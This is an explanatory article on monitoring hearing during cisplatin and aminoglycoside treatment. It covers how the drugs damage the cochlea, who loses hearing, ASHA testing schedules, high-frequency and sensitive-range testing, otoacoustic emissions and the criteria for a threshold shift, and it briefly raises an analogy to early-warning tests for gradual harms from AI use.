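# Serial hearing tests during cisplatin and aminoglycoside treatment, and whether deployed AI systems need similar early-warning tests

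## How the drugs damage hearing before the patient notices

Cisplatin is a platinum-based cancer drug, and the aminoglycosides are a class of antibiotics that includes gentamicin, amikacin and kanamycin. Both can permanently damage the inner ear (ototoxicity). The damage builds up with treatment and usually begins at pitches so high that patients do not notice the loss. Audiologists, the specialists who measure hearing, therefore repeat their tests during treatment, hoping to find the damage before it affects the pitches needed to understand speech. Some harms from using AI may also build up unnoticed, for instance when people slowly lose a skill because they let AI do the task for them. It is an open question whether repeated tests could catch those harms early too.

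### Pitch, loudness and the audiogram

The pitch of a sound depends on how fast the air vibrates. One kilohertz (kHz) is a thousand vibrations a second. Young people with healthy ears hear up to nearly 20 kHz, but most of what a listener needs to understand speech lies between about 0.5 and 4 kHz, although consonants such as s and f also carry energy above that. Decibels (dB) measure loudness, and each increase of 10 dB means ten times the sound power. Audiologists set zero at about the quietest tone that healthy young adults can hear at each pitch.

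In the standard hearing test, a person listens to single tones through earphones and signals when they hear one. The quietest tone they can hear at a given pitch is their hearing threshold at that pitch, so a higher threshold means worse hearing. An audiogram is a chart of these thresholds, with one line for each ear. Ordinary tests cover 0.25 to 8 kHz. Testing the extended high frequencies, which are those above 8 kHz, takes special equipment and extra time, as Baguley and Prayuenyong (2019) point out in *Looking beyond the audiogram in ototoxicity associated with platinum-based chemotherapy*.

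A single audiogram cannot show how much hearing loss a drug has caused. Age and noise, like these drugs, tend to affect high-pitched hearing first, so an older patient's audiogram may look like drug damage even before the first dose. Audiologists therefore need a baseline, measured before treatment or as early in it as possible. They then look for a significant shift, meaning a change from baseline larger than a threshold set in advance to exclude ordinary test variation.

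The thresholds depend on the cochlea, a fluid-filled tube coiled like a snail shell. Illamola, Sherwin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms, prevention, and management of aminoglycoside-induced hearing loss in neonates and children*, draw it unrolled, as a strip on which each place responds to one pitch. The highest pitches are at the base, where sound enters, and the lowest are at the far end, the apex. Four rows of hair cells, which are sensory cells topped with a tuft of fine bristles, run along the strip. One row, the inner hair cells, passes the sound on to the hearing nerve. The other three rows are outer hair cells, which lengthen and shorten in time with the vibration, amplifying it so that faint sounds are audible. Outer hair cells are more vulnerable to both drugs than inner hair cells, and they do not grow back in humans or other mammals.

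### How the drugs reach and kill the cells

An injected aminoglycoside reaches the fluids of the inner ear within minutes, according to *Predictive model for aminoglycoside induced ototoxicity*. It enters hair cells mainly through channels that the cells need for hearing. When sound bends a cell's bristles, channels at their tips open and let in charged particles, producing the current that serves as the cell's signal. The channels are also wide enough for the drug. *Aminoglycosides-Related Ototoxicity* reports that a voltage of 120 to 150 millivolts across the cell's surface pulls the positively charged drug inward. The drug then appears unable to leave by the same route. Laboratory work in *Functional Hair Cell Mechanotransducer Channels Are Required for Aminoglycoside Ototoxicity* indicates that the damage depends on these channels working.

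Once inside the cell, the drug disrupts the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Aminoglycosides kill bacteria by binding to the machinery that builds their proteins, and mitochondria have similar machinery. According to a review by Illamola and colleagues, faulty proteins weaken the energy supply, and the cell fills with reactive oxygen, unstable molecules that damage membranes and DNA. Calcium then rises to toxic levels and sets off the cell's self-destruction programmes. In rodents and cultured tissue this process takes roughly one to three days, though the reviewers warn against applying that timetable to patients.

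Cisplatin enters cells partly through carrier proteins that normally import other substances, such as copper. Callejo, Sedó-Cabezón and colleagues (2015) explain in *Cisplatin-Induced Ototoxicity* that cells contain far less chloride than blood does, so once the drug is inside, water replaces the chloride in its molecule and leaves a reactive form of platinum that binds to DNA. In a tumour, this kills dividing cells. Hair cells do not divide, but Iațentiuc, Cozma and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Ototoxicity to Otoprotection* two other ways they die: platinum binds to mitochondrial DNA and severely impairs the cell's energy supply, and enzymes produce reactive oxygen faster than the cell can clear it. In laboratory animals, the outermost row of outer hair cells dies first.

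Sources disagree about where the platinum collects. Iațentiuc and colleagues name the outer hair cells. Breglio, Rusheen and colleagues (2017), in *Cisplatin is retained in the cochlea indefinitely following chemotherapy*, measured it in mice and in ears from deceased patients. They found the highest concentrations in the stria vascularis, a band of tissue on the cochlea's side wall, and no particular build-up in hair cells. Their measurements deserve more weight than a general statement in a review. The stria maintains the voltage that drives current through the hair cells. In the treated mice that voltage fell, and outer hair cells responded more weakly even in parts of the cochlea where they had survived. Cisplatin therefore probably damages hearing in two ways, by killing hair cells and by reducing the voltage that the surviving ones depend on.

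Nobody has fully explained why the base is damaged first. Channels in hair cells at the base open more readily and pass more current, which would let in more aminoglycoside. Cells there also hold less glutathione, a substance that neutralises reactive oxygen. For cisplatin, Breglio and colleagues found the strongest platinum signal in the stria at the base. *NOX2 Contributes to High‐Frequency Outer Hair Cell Vulnerability in the Cochlea* (Qi, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also implicates NOX2, an enzyme that produces reactive oxygen. In mice given the aminoglycoside neomycin, cells containing NOX2 were 28 times as common at the base as at the apex. Mice without the NOX2 gene lost fewer hair cells, with the clearest benefit at the base. But the mice had little NOX2 anywhere along the strip before the drug, so the enzyme may be part of the injury itself, which would leave the base's initial vulnerability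 unexplained.

The order in which the drugs damage hearing is better established than the cause. *Genetic susceptibility to aminoglycoside cochleotoxicity* (Ghafari, Ramma and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 adults in Cape Town who were taking kanamycin for drug-resistant tuberculosis, and tested their hearing up to 16 kHz. By week 4, 57% had a significant shift in hearing, and for most of them it was confined to pitches from 9 to 16 kHz. By week 12, 82% had a shift. Between weeks 4 and 12, the share of all patients with damage in the ordinary test range rose from 15% to 47%. Even at week 12, 47 of the 84 patients with a shift had no hearing impairment in that range by the World Health Organization's grading, so they would have passed an ordinary test read in the usual way.

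The study had no untreated comparison group, so some of the 82% may be chance variation between tests. But chance would not make the damage move steadily from high to low frequencies. Cisplatin damage follows the same pattern. According to Callejo and colleagues, ordinary tests first detect loss above 4 kHz, and the loss reaches the conversational range of 0.5 to 3 kHz once the total dose passes about 400 milligrams per square metre of body surface (mg/m²).

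### Why hearing can worsen after the last dose

Breglio and colleagues gave mice three cycles of cisplatin, each with four days of injections and ten days of recovery. In most organs, platinum rose during the injections and fell during recovery, but in the cochlea it rose with each cycle without falling during recovery. Sixty days after the regimen ended, platinum had dropped by 89% in the blood serum but had not measurably dropped in the cochlea as a whole. The animals' hearing deteriorated during some of the recovery periods as well as during the injections.

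Human cochleas also retain platinum, which the team found in patients at least 18 months after their last infusion. The one child in the sample had more platinum in the cochlea than any adult, despite having received a lower dose than most of them. Data from one child is weak evidence, but it is consistent with children's higher risk of hearing loss.

*Progressive Sensorineural Hearing Loss Following Cisplatin Chemotherapy* (Ruggiero, Picciotti and colleagues, 2026) offers two reasons why platinum stays in the inner ear. The barrier between the blood and the inner ear appears to let cisplatin in more easily than out. Bone also binds platinum and may release it slowly into the blood for years, exposing the cochlea again at a low level. *Platinum accumulation in chemotherapy* cites a study in which survivors with more platinum in their blood 5 to 20 years after treatment had worse ototoxicity.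 However, people who received more cisplatin would have both more residual platinum and more damage from the treatment itself, so the correlation is weaker evidence of continuing harm than it looks. Platinum clearly stays in the body. It plausibly continues to do harm, and the mouse results support that inference.

Late worsening is well documented in children, though its frequency is uncertain. Ruggiero and colleagues report a French series of 120 children in which 5% of audiograms showed at least moderate damage at the end of therapy, 11% soon afterwards and 44% after more than two years. Children with hearing trouble may have come back for tests more often, so the share of children with damage perhaps rose less than the share of audiograms. In another cohort, of 160 children, 8.6% deteriorated after chemotherapy ended. *Standardizing ototoxicity monitoring for children treated with cisplatin*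 (Knight, Drenovak and colleagues, 2026) puts progression at 20 to 50% of childhood survivors. A good result at the last dose therefore does not rule out later hearing loss. The same caution applies to aminoglycosides, which remain in hair cells for months.

### How many people lose hearing, and who

Knight and colleagues estimate that 50 to 60% of children who receive cisplatin lose hearing permanently. Estimates for adults range from about 20 to 80%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how studies measure hearing loss. Mirabile, Vukatana and colleagues (2026), in *Cisplatin-Induced Ototoxicity in Head and Neck Cancer*, declined to pool 30 studies because the outcomes were too different. The lowest figure, 13%, was for only severe and irreversible loss after weekly low doses, while the highest, 72%, was the share of survivors who failed a screening tone at one or more pitches.

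Rates of hearing loss from aminoglycosides vary even more, from 2 to 63% in children. For drug-resistant tuberculosis, *Pharmacological Approaches to Hearing Loss* cites a meta-analysis of 18 studies in which 40.6% of patients overall and 49.7% of those on kanamycin had hearing loss. The Cape Town figure of 82% is higher at least partly because the researchers tested higher pitches and counted smaller changes. Gentamicin, also an aminoglycoside, mainly damages the balance organs next to the cochlea rather than the cochlea itself.

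Children under five face the greatest risk from cisplatin and lose hearing earlier in treatment. Radiation to the head and other drugs that harm the ear add to the risk, as does poor kidney function, which leaves more drug in the body for longer. Premature babies are especially vulnerable to aminoglycosides because their kidneys and the barrier around the inner ear are immature. Genes can outweigh all these factors, and people with the mitochondrial variant m.1555A>G can suffer profound hearing loss after a single standard course of an aminoglycoside.

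Total dose is the most reliable predictor of cisplatin hearing damage across groups of patients, but it doesn't predict an individual patient's damage well. Ruggiero and colleagues cite a study of 488 men with germ cell tumours in which hearing thresholds at 4 kHz and above were 3.2 dB worse for each additional 100 mg/m² of cisplatin. That is less than the 5 dB step audiologists usually use to adjust the loudness of a test tone.

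Konrad-Martin, Polaski and colleagues (2023), in *Audiologists’ perceived value of ototoxicity management and barriers to implementation*, point to a larger group of 1,410 survivors of testicular cancer. About 86% of these men had received a total dose of 300 or 400 mg/m². Yet 22% had no threshold above 20 dB at any pitch up to 12 kHz, while 19% had severe or profound loss at one or more pitches. Age accounts for part of the difference, and because there were no baseline tests, some of the loss may have predated the drug. Still, a doctor could not have told from the dose alone which men had severe loss and which had normal hearing.

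The size of each dose seems to affect hearing damage independently of the total dose. In Mirabile and colleagues' study of 96 patients with head and neck cancer, severe irreversible damage occurred in 56% of those on large doses every three weeks and 13% of those on smaller weekly doses. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for total dose, age and radiation to the cochlea. However, doctors had chosen the schedules, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

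### What patients and doctors miss

Among the 1,410 survivors, 78% had a threshold above 20 dB at some pitch, but only 35% reported any difficulty hearing. When the researchers compared each man's own rating with the severity on his audiogram, 65% had underestimated their loss, 27% had judged it correctly and 8% had overestimated it. Part of this underestimation comes from the method, which counts a man with a poor threshold at 12 kHz alone as underestimating his loss if he reports no difficulty, although he may have none in daily life. Some men did notice problems when only the highest pitches were affected. Of those whose loss was confined to 10 and 12 kHz, 26% reported some difficulty, compared with 19% of men with no measured loss.

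Other groups show a similar gap between test results and what patients notice. Mirabile and colleagues describe a clinic where 72% of 1,176 cancer survivors failed a screening tone, and only 54% of those who failed had noticed a problem. *Early Detection of Ototoxicity Using Serial Mobile Audiometry* reports that ten of 18 patients developed threshold changes compatible with ototoxicity during treatment, while scores on hearing questionnaires did not change significantly. With so few patients, the questionnaires could have missed a modest effect. *Cisplatin-associated ototoxicity amongst cervical cancer patients* shows the delay directly in a South African cohort, where 11% of women reported hearing difficulty at baseline, 22% one month after cisplatin ended and 32% at six months.

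Doctors can miss even the symptoms that patients notice. Konrad-Martin and colleagues describe a study of 43 people on cisplatin for head and neck cancer. Thirty-one reported developing tinnitus, a ringing or hissing with no outside source, but their oncologists recorded it in only seven and rated all but one case as mild.

*Genetic Variants as Predictive Markers for Ototoxicity and Nephrotoxicity* (Driessen, Ham and colleagues, 2019) compared doctors' grades with audiograms in a Dutch study called PRONE. Physicians who asked patients about their hearing recorded new grade 2 or 3 loss in 7 of 92. Audiograms showed loss of those grades, which meant a threshold rise of more than 25 dB at 2, 4 or 8 kHz, in 27 of 79. The paper lists the other 52 as having grade 1 hearing loss, but its grade 1 includes any shift up to 25 dB, apparently even no shift, so the study does not show that every patient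 lost hearing. Some of the measured loss may have come from the middle ear, where radiotherapy can cause swelling. Tests that bypass the middle ear showed no loss in 41 of the 55 patients with results.

Audiograms and patients' reports of their hearing can't substitute for each other. In *A Prospective Multicenter Observational Study Investigating the Concordance Between Patient-Reported Hearing Loss* (2026), two standard grading scales for audiograms had almost no correlation with patients' own accounts (−0.10 and 0.04). Complaints also don't reliably lead to tests. Konrad-Martin and colleagues cite a review of 379 patients on cisplatin at one Californian hospital, where the records of 24% mentioned hearing complaints and 4.5% had a hearing test during treatment.

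## Running the tests: baseline, pitches and schedule

In 1994 the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), the professional body for audiologists in the United States, published *Audiologic Management of Individuals Receiving Cochleotoxic Drug Therapy*, a step-by-step procedure for testing patients on these drugs. Researchers still use parts of it, and Ghafari and colleagues took their definition of a significant shift from it. The first step is to find the patients, and ASHA advises audiologists to work with the hospital pharmacy to build a register of everyone receiving a drug that can harm the ear. Before treatment, the audiologist explains which symptoms to report, such as ringing or a feeling of fullness in the ear, and warns the patient that loud noise can add to the damage.

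### The baseline

A single course of cisplatin can cause measurable hearing loss. ASHA therefore wants the baseline test done within the week before the first dose, or at the latest 24 hours after it. For aminoglycosides, the limit is 72 hours after the first dose. This longer limit comes from animal experiments in which large doses of kanamycin caused visible damage to the cochlea only after more than 72 hours. ASHA's committee accepted that figure "in the absence of more precise data". It asked for an earlier baseline in patients who also take loop diuretics, drugs that increase urine output and can make aminoglycosides more harmful to the ear.

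A baseline test within the 72-hour limit may still come too late, because a hair cell may start to fail before it looks damaged under a microscope. If so, a test on the third day would record a threshold that the drug had already raised, and every later shift would look smaller than it was. A test before the first dose avoids this, but treatment can't always wait. Hecker, Remke and colleagues studied 83 children with cancer at a German hospital in *Distortion product otoacoustic emission (DPOAE) reveals hearing loss up to 16 kHz* (2026), and had no pre-treatment measurements for many of them because doctors needed to start chemotherapy urgently.

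ASHA asks for a baseline that is as complete as the patient can manage. The audiologist measures thresholds in both ears from 0.25 to 8 kHz and, where the equipment allows, at about eight more pitches from 9 to 20 kHz. Many patients can't hear the highest tones at any loudness. The audiologist records which ones, since a tone the patient never heard can't later count as lost. The audiologist then retests two or three of the tones, and if the second threshold is within 5 dB of the first, the patient's responses count as reliable. The audiologist also examines the ear canal and checks the middle ear to help rule out wax, infection or fluid, any of which can raise thresholds while the cochlea is healthy. ASHA also recommends testing how well the patient recognises spoken words.

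### Repeat tests during and after treatment

Patients on cisplatin have a repeat test in the 24 hours before each dose. By then the effects of the previous dose have had time to appear, and the doctor can see the result before giving the next one. Aminoglycoside doses are closer together, so ASHA recommends a test every two to three days, or at least once a week if that is impractical. Anyone who reports symptoms should have a test at once. If a test shows a shift, the audiologist repeats it within 24 hours and tells the doctor immediately if the shift is still there.

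The most recent schedule for children appears in an October 2026 position paper that Knight and colleagues wrote for a working group of the German-Indonesian Society for Medicine. The paper draws on earlier international guidelines and bases the number of tests on the size of each cisplatin dose.

| | ASHA, cisplatin | ASHA, aminoglycosides | Knight and colleagues, children on cisplatin |
|---|---|---|---|
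| Baseline | Within a week before the first dose, at most 24 hours after it | Before the first dose or within 72 hours after it | Before the first dose, or as soon as possible after the first cycle |
| During treatment | In the 24 hours before each dose | Every 2 to 3 days, or at least weekly | Every cycle if the dose per cycle is above 50 mg/m²; every other cycle if it is lower and the child has no other risk factors |
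| End of treatment | As soon as possible | As soon as possible | 4 to 12 weeks after treatment |
| Later | 3 and 6 months; for children also 1 year | 3 and 6 months; for children also 1 year | Every year up to age 6, every two years from 6 to 12, every five years after that |

The later tests are meant to detect delayed hearing loss, which may be caused by platinum that remains in the cochlea. If ASHA's follow-up tests show a change, the patient returns for weekly tests until hearing is stable. Under the schedule for children, a child of any age with hearing loss has a test every year, and more often if the loss is progressing.

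Knight and colleagues follow children for much longer than ASHA did, but their minimum standard asks for less during treatment, with only a baseline and one test within three months of the last dose. Tests in between are an ideal for hospitals with more resources, especially for children at high risk. They wanted a standard that most clinics in the world could meet, and many hospitals now do less than this. But a hospital that does only the minimum will find hearing loss after the last dose, when it can arrange hearing aids or help at school but can no longer change the treatment.

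National testing protocols for these drugs differ widely. According to *Prevention and management of hearing loss in patients receiving ototoxic medications*, Brazil's protocol calls for weekly tests but only from 0.5 to 4 kHz, where damage usually appears late. India's covers pitches up to 8 kHz but tests only every two months. In Cape Town, Ghafari and colleagues tested up to 16 kHz roughly every four weeks, and more than half of their patients already had a shift at the first repeat test. Weekly tests would have given those patients about three earlier chances of detection.

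### Which pitches change first

ASHA's simplest repeat test covers only 0.25 to 8 kHz, but the ASHA committee preferred to include higher pitches. The main evidence came from Stephen Fausti, a hearing researcher in Portland, Oregon, who chaired the committee. His team repeatedly tested hospital patients at ordinary pitches and at 9 to 20 kHz, and noted the pitches at which their hearing first changed.

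*High-frequency audiometric monitoring for early detection of aminoglycoside ototoxicity* (Fausti, Henry and colleagues, 1992) followed 53 patients. Hearing worsened in 47% of ears, and in 71% of those the loss appeared first in the high range. *High-Frequency Monitoring for Early Detection of Cisplatin Ototoxicity* (Fausti, Henry and colleagues, 1993) found hearing loss in 84% of the ears of patients on cisplatin. Again, 71% of the losses appeared first at 8 kHz or above.

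*High-Frequency Audiometric Monitoring Strategies for Early Detection of Ototoxicity* (Fausti, Larson and colleagues, 1994) gives the clearest breakdown of which pitches are affected first. It covered 222 ears in 123 patients treated with cisplatin or an aminoglycoside. Among ears whose hearing changed, the first change was only above 8 kHz in 62.5%, only at ordinary pitches in 13.5%, and in both ranges at the same test in 24.0%. Testing only above 8 kHz would therefore have caught 86.5% of first changes.

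The 24.0% depends partly on how often the team tested. If damage began at the high pitches and spread to lower ones between two visits, the audiologist would have found both changes together, and more frequent tests might have shown the high pitches changing first. Some of the ears that changed first at ordinary pitches probably couldn't hear the high tones to begin with. Chance variation between tests may account for others, and none of these three studies reported an untreated group that would show how many.

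*An individualized, sensitive frequency range for early detection of ototoxicity* (Fausti, Henry and colleagues, 1999) is a larger analysis by the same team, with data from 370 patients. The abstracts do not mention any overlap in patients between these studies, but the drugs, the methods and many of the authors are the same, so the later papers may include data from the earlier ones. Counting them as four independent confirmations would be a mistake. The Cape Town results, from a different team three decades later, are better evidence that the pattern is general.

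### Five pitches chosen for each patient

A traditional hearing assessment for these drugs takes 20 to 25 minutes, according to *Fixed-level frequency threshold testing for ototoxicity monitoring* (Rieke, Clavier and colleagues). Many patients are too ill to concentrate for that long. Fausti's team therefore looked for a shorter test, and found that early damage tended to show up at five neighbouring pitches near the top of each person's hearing. These pitches are the patient's sensitive range. *Development and Validation of a Cisplatin Dose-Ototoxicity Model* (Dille, Wilmington and colleagues, 2012) defines the range slightly more broadly, as the octave (a doubling of pitch) below the highest pitch the patient can hear.

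ASHA's five pitches are the highest five neighbouring tones that the patient could hear at 100 dB or less at baseline. (These decibels measure physical sound pressure, so 0 dB is the same pressure at every pitch, unlike on an audiogram.) For someone with fairly good hearing, the pitches might be 8, 9, 10, 11.2 and 12.5 kHz. Each step is a sixth of an octave, so each tone is about 12% higher than the one before. ASHA recommends the shortcut for patients who can't manage the full test.

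In the 1992 study, the five pitches would have detected a hearing shift in 82% of the ears where the full set of tones had detected one. The figure was 94% in 1993 and 89.2% in 1994. In 1999 it was 84% for aminoglycosides and 94% for cisplatin. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the team used the same patients to locate the sensitive range and to calculate detection. In 1999 the team was still testing the shorter method on new patients. The rates also measure agreement with a longer hearing test, and a shift that both tests recorded could still have been due to chance.

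In the 1994 study, testing five pitches chosen for each patient did slightly better than testing the entire range from 9 to 20 kHz (89.2% against 86.5%), probably because some patients have no hearing left in that upper range. Suppose a 68-year-old woman with throat cancer hears nothing above 8 kHz. A test at 12 kHz would be useless because she couldn't hear the tone even before treatment. Her sensitive range is instead 5, 5.6, 6.3, 7.1 and 8 kHz. Patients like her are common. *Proposed comprehensive ototoxicity monitoring program for VA healthcare (COMP-VA)* (2014) estimated that at least 4,000 United States veterans would receive cisplatin that year, most of whom already had significant hearing loss.

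An ordinary audiogram includes only two of the pitches near the top of the patient's hearing range, 6 and 8 kHz. *Early Detection of Ototoxicity Using 1/6th-Octave Steps* (Fausti, Helt and colleagues, 2003) also tested the pitches in between, using sixth-octave steps below 9 kHz. Of 210 ears with an initial hearing change, the ordinary pitches alone would have missed 76 (36%) or caught them later. Some of those 76 changes may not have been real, because testing more tones makes a false shift more likely. *Evaluation of Audiometric Threshold Shift Criteria for Ototoxicity Monitoring* (Konrad-Martin, James and colleagues, 2010) also found a benefit when it compared 41 patients on cisplatin with 28 on antibiotics that do not harm the ear. At the final test, though not at an early one, smaller steps separated the two groups better when the rule required a shift at two or more neighbouring pitches.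 Third-octave steps worked about as well as sixth-octave steps and took less time.

### One patient through three cycles

The invented patient is due to receive three large doses of cisplatin, three weeks apart. The audiologist tests her baseline hearing four days before the first dose, then tests her again the day before each later dose and soon after treatment ends. The thresholds below, in dB, are for her right ear.

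| Pitch | Baseline | Before dose 2 | Before dose 3 | After dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kHz | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 5.6 kHz | 40 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 6.3 kHz | 50 | 55 | 55 | 65 |
| 7.1 kHz | 55 | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| 8 kHz | 65 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

Before the second dose, no threshold has moved by more than 5 dB and one has improved, which is ordinary variation. Before the third dose, her threshold has risen by 10 dB at 7.1 kHz and by 15 dB at 8 kHz. ASHA's rule counts a rise of 10 dB or more at two neighbouring pitches, or of 20 dB at a single pitch, so this is a possible shift. The audiologist checks her middle ear and repeats the test the next morning. The rise is still there, and the audiologist tells the doctor before the infusion starts.

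An ordinary audiogram on the same day would have shown a rise of 15 dB at 8 kHz and perhaps 5 dB at 6 kHz, which does not meet the rule. Suppose the doctor gives the third dose, and at the next test 8 kHz is 25 dB worse than at baseline. The ordinary audiogram now shows the damage too, but testing in finer steps warned the doctor three weeks earlier, before the last dose instead of after it. The patient may not have noticed anything, since her hearing at 5 kHz and below is the same as when she started.

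### Otoacoustic emissions, for patients who can't respond

All these tests depend on the patient signalling reliably, which babies and patients who are unconscious or very ill can't do. According to Hecker and colleagues, testing above 8 kHz is usually unsuitable for children under eight, and preschool children can manage tones only up to about 6 kHz.

Measuring otoacoustic emissions avoids this problem because the patient only has to keep fairly still. When outer hair cells amplify a sound, they also produce faint sounds that travel back out to the ear canal, where a small microphone picks them up. The usual method plays two tones together. If they are at 5 and 6 kHz, a healthy ear produces an additional tone at 4 kHz, which is twice the lower pitch minus the higher one. *Pulsed DPOAEs in serial measurements* explains that this emission reflects the outer hair cells near the place that responds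 to the higher of the two tones played, here 6 kHz. If the emission has weakened since baseline, those cells are probably working less well.

In 1994 ASHA considered otoacoustic emissions promising but too little studied for specific rules. Knight and colleagues now include them at every age and, in babies, back them up with a brainstem test, which uses electrodes on the head to record how the hearing nerve and brainstem respond to short tones. A baby has both tests at baseline and at the end of treatment. In between, the audiologist relies on emissions and repeats the brainstem test if the emissions suggest a hearing loss or the doctor needs to make a treatment decision. Illamola and colleagues put the brainstem test first for newborns on aminoglycosides, and recommend doing it with portable equipment while the baby sleeps naturally. Older children who won't lie still may need sedation,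 because muscle activity disturbs the recording.

Emissions agree with audiograms fairly well but not perfectly. *Distortion-product otoacoustic emission test performance for ototoxicity monitoring* (2011) studied 24 veterans on cisplatin and combined their emissions with their dose and baseline hearing. The combination scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of ears with and without hearing changes. Emissions alone would have scored lower, and the method still needed testing on other patients.

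Yu, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of the Effectiveness of Monitoring Cisplatin-Induced Ototoxicity*, compared the two tests in ten adults before each cisplatin cycle. Audiometry found a shift in four patients. Emissions weakened in those four and in a fifth, whom the team counted as a false alarm, but the tests identified the same ears in only two patients. The emissions results also depended on how much weakening counted as a change. Eight of 20 ears had changed under the team's rule, but only three would have under a different published rule. There is no international agreement on which rule to use.

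In the largest recent comparison, Hecker and colleagues obtained usable emissions up to 16 kHz in all 153 test sessions but reliable audiograms in only 60, which is strong evidence that emissions are easier to measure in children. It is much less clear which test is right when they disagree. In 140 sessions where the team could compare the two at ordinary pitches, audiograms indicated hearing loss in 22 and emissions confirmed it in three. The team concludes that the other 19 audiograms were false positives, since young or frightened children may fail to respond to tones they can hear. But emissions could also have missed real losses, and without a third test we cannot tell how many errors each test made.

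Fluid in the middle ear can block emissions, and ears that have already lost many outer hair cells may produce none to measure. The emissions equipment in most clinics stops at 8 kHz, below the pitches where damage usually begins in people with good hearing. Hecker's team reached 16 kHz with a method it developed. For patients who can respond, audiometry at high pitches remains the better-established test, and emissions are a useful addition.

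### Faster tests, tablets and a blood marker

Rieke and colleagues developed a test that takes about 30 seconds. It finds the highest pitch a listener can hear at a fixed 80 dB of sound pressure by changing the pitch while the listener signals whether the tone is still audible. The team tried it on 29 people aged 23 to 35 with normal hearing, at least four times each over three weeks or more. Results varied by an average of 0.05 octaves between sessions, or about half a kilohertz for someone who hears up to 16 kHz. They also agreed closely with a test of seven pitches in the sensitive range that took about four and a half minutes.

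However, the study tested only healthy young adults, who are the easiest people to test, and included no patients. The single result, the highest pitch audible at 80 dB, can also miss hearing loss. If a patient's threshold at some pitch rises from 30 to 60 dB, the patient can still hear that tone at 80 dB, and the highest audible pitch may not change. The test is better suited to identifying patients who need a longer test than to replacing the longer test.

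Portable equipment saves ill patients a trip to a soundproof booth. In *Early Detection of Ototoxicity Using Serial Mobile Audiometry, Otoacoustic Emissions Testing*, Mehta, Awad and colleagues (2026) tested 23 people aged 13 to 36 in London, using a tablet in the quietest room available on the cancer unit. Patients completed 86.5% of the planned hearing tests overall, but only 64.7% at one visit. Background noise exceeded the recommended limit in 24% of sessions, usually by only a few decibels. As ASHA points out, this kind of noise interferes mainly with low tones, so it matters less for the high pitches where drug damage starts.

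The tablet test still required an audiologist. Patients ran it themselves only from 10 to 16 kHz, with help when they needed it, and an audiologist did the rest by hand. Seven of 45 people considered for the study could not join because no audiologist was free for the baseline. Accuracy is also a concern. In studies that Mehta and colleagues cite, 80 to 96% of tablet results were within 10 dB of results from a standard clinical device, but a 10 dB difference is as large as the shifts audiologists look for. A patient should therefore have every test on the same equipment, so that a constant error largely cancels out when the audiologist compares each result with the baseline.

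A blood test would need no quiet room and no cooperation beyond giving a sample. The leading candidate is prestin, the protein that makes outer hair cells lengthen and shorten, which may leak into the blood when the cells are damaged. It is not ready to guide treatment. Mehta and colleagues measured it in 126 samples from 18 patients. Levels tended to be higher in those whose hearing worsened, but the group was too small to establish a difference. The team also didn't test patients on other chemotherapy, so something besides cisplatin could explain the pattern. The paper reports hearing loss in 18 of all 23 patients in one place and in ten of the 18 who gave blood in another. Both counts can't be right under the same definition, because even if all five patients who gave no blood lost hearing, the total would be only 15.

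### How much warning the tests give

None of these studies directly measured lead time, meaning the time or further exposure between a test detecting a change and the patient noticing it unaided. They show the order in which pitches change. For example, *Early changes in auditory function as a result of platinum chemotherapy* (2007) tested 32 children and young people. Hearing worsened in both ears at ordinary pitches in 20, emissions weakened in 26, and 16 of the 17 who could take the test above 8 kHz had losses there. The authors' pilot data suggested that the high pitches and emissions changed first, but the paper reported no interval. Yu and colleagues cite a comparison, possibly involving some of the same children, in which high-pitch audiometry found the change before emissions in nine of 21 children and emissions found it first in one.

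To measure lead time, researchers need to record when each patient first notices a problem. In Yu's study, none of the four patients with hearing loss noticed it during or after treatment, so lead time could not be calculated. Seven other patients had dropped out, and Yu's team observed that people who felt their hearing was fine tended to neglect the tests. Mehta's team collected the necessary information by testing hearing and asking about symptoms at each visit, but reported the symptoms only as totals.

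The Cape Town results give a rough estimate of how much earlier high-pitch tests detect damage than ordinary ones. More than half of the patients had a shift at some pitch by week 4, but fewer than half had damage at ordinary pitches even by week 12. Across the whole group, then, damage reached the ordinary range about two months or more after it first appeared. Patients probably became aware of it later still, because many people with measurable loss at ordinary pitches don't notice it. But this estimate is for daily kanamycin, and some patients' hearing may deteriorate much faster than the group average. In Fausti's 1994 study, testing the high pitches gave no extra warning for the 24% of ears that changed in both ranges at once.

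## Telling a real shift from test variation

Healthy people rarely produce the same audiogram twice. Their attention wanders, the earphones sit a little differently, and they guess at tones they are unsure of. If audiologists test both ears at many pitches over many visits, some patients will seem to get worse when their hearing hasn't changed. A doctor who cuts a cancer patient's dose for that reason weakens the treatment needlessly. But if the audiologist dismisses a real loss as chance, the next dose may damage the patient's hearing further.

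Before 1994, researchers used different rules for deciding when a patient's hearing had changed. Some counted a 15 dB rise in hearing threshold at one pitch, others required 20 dB, others averaged several pitches, and many reported no rule. ASHA found that published rates of hearing damage from cisplatin ranged from 3% to 100%, and attributed part of that range to the differing rules.

### The ASHA rule

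ASHA's own rule compares each later test with the baseline. A patient has a significant shift if at least one of these is true:

- the threshold has risen by 20 dB or more at any one pitch;
- the threshold has risen by 10 dB or more at any two adjacent test pitches;
- the patient no longer responds at three consecutive pitches where they responded at baseline.

In each case a repeat test must confirm the change.

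The third criterion is for the highest tones. Suppose a patient could only just hear 11.2, 12.5 and 14 kHz at the equipment's loudest setting, and now hears none of them. The patient has lost hearing, but the audiologist can't measure how much because the new thresholds are louder than the equipment can play. Few patients qualify this way. In *A longitudinal community-based ototoxicity monitoring programme and treatment effects for drug-resistant tuberculosis*, 100 of 194 South African patients had a significant shift by the end of treatment. Eighty-two met the first criterion, 84 the second and 8 the third, with many patients meeting more than one.

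The second criterion accepts a smaller rise because the rise must appear at two neighbouring pitches. ASHA relied on an older study of test variation, which found that chance shifts occurred independently at scattered pitches. Drug damage spreads along the cochlea, so it tends to affect neighbouring pitches together. If a patient with stable hearing has a 5% chance of testing 10 dB worse at any one pitch, the chance of at least one such rise across five pitches is 23%, but the chance of two side by side is about 1%.

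That calculation assumes independent errors, but fluid in the middle ear, a badly placed earphone or a tired patient can raise several neighbouring thresholds at once. Requiring shifts at adjacent frequencies doesn't rule out these errors, which is one reason for the repeat test. By the next day the patient may have rested, and the audiologist will have refitted the earphones. Fluid can last for weeks, though, so a retest doesn't replace the middle-ear check.

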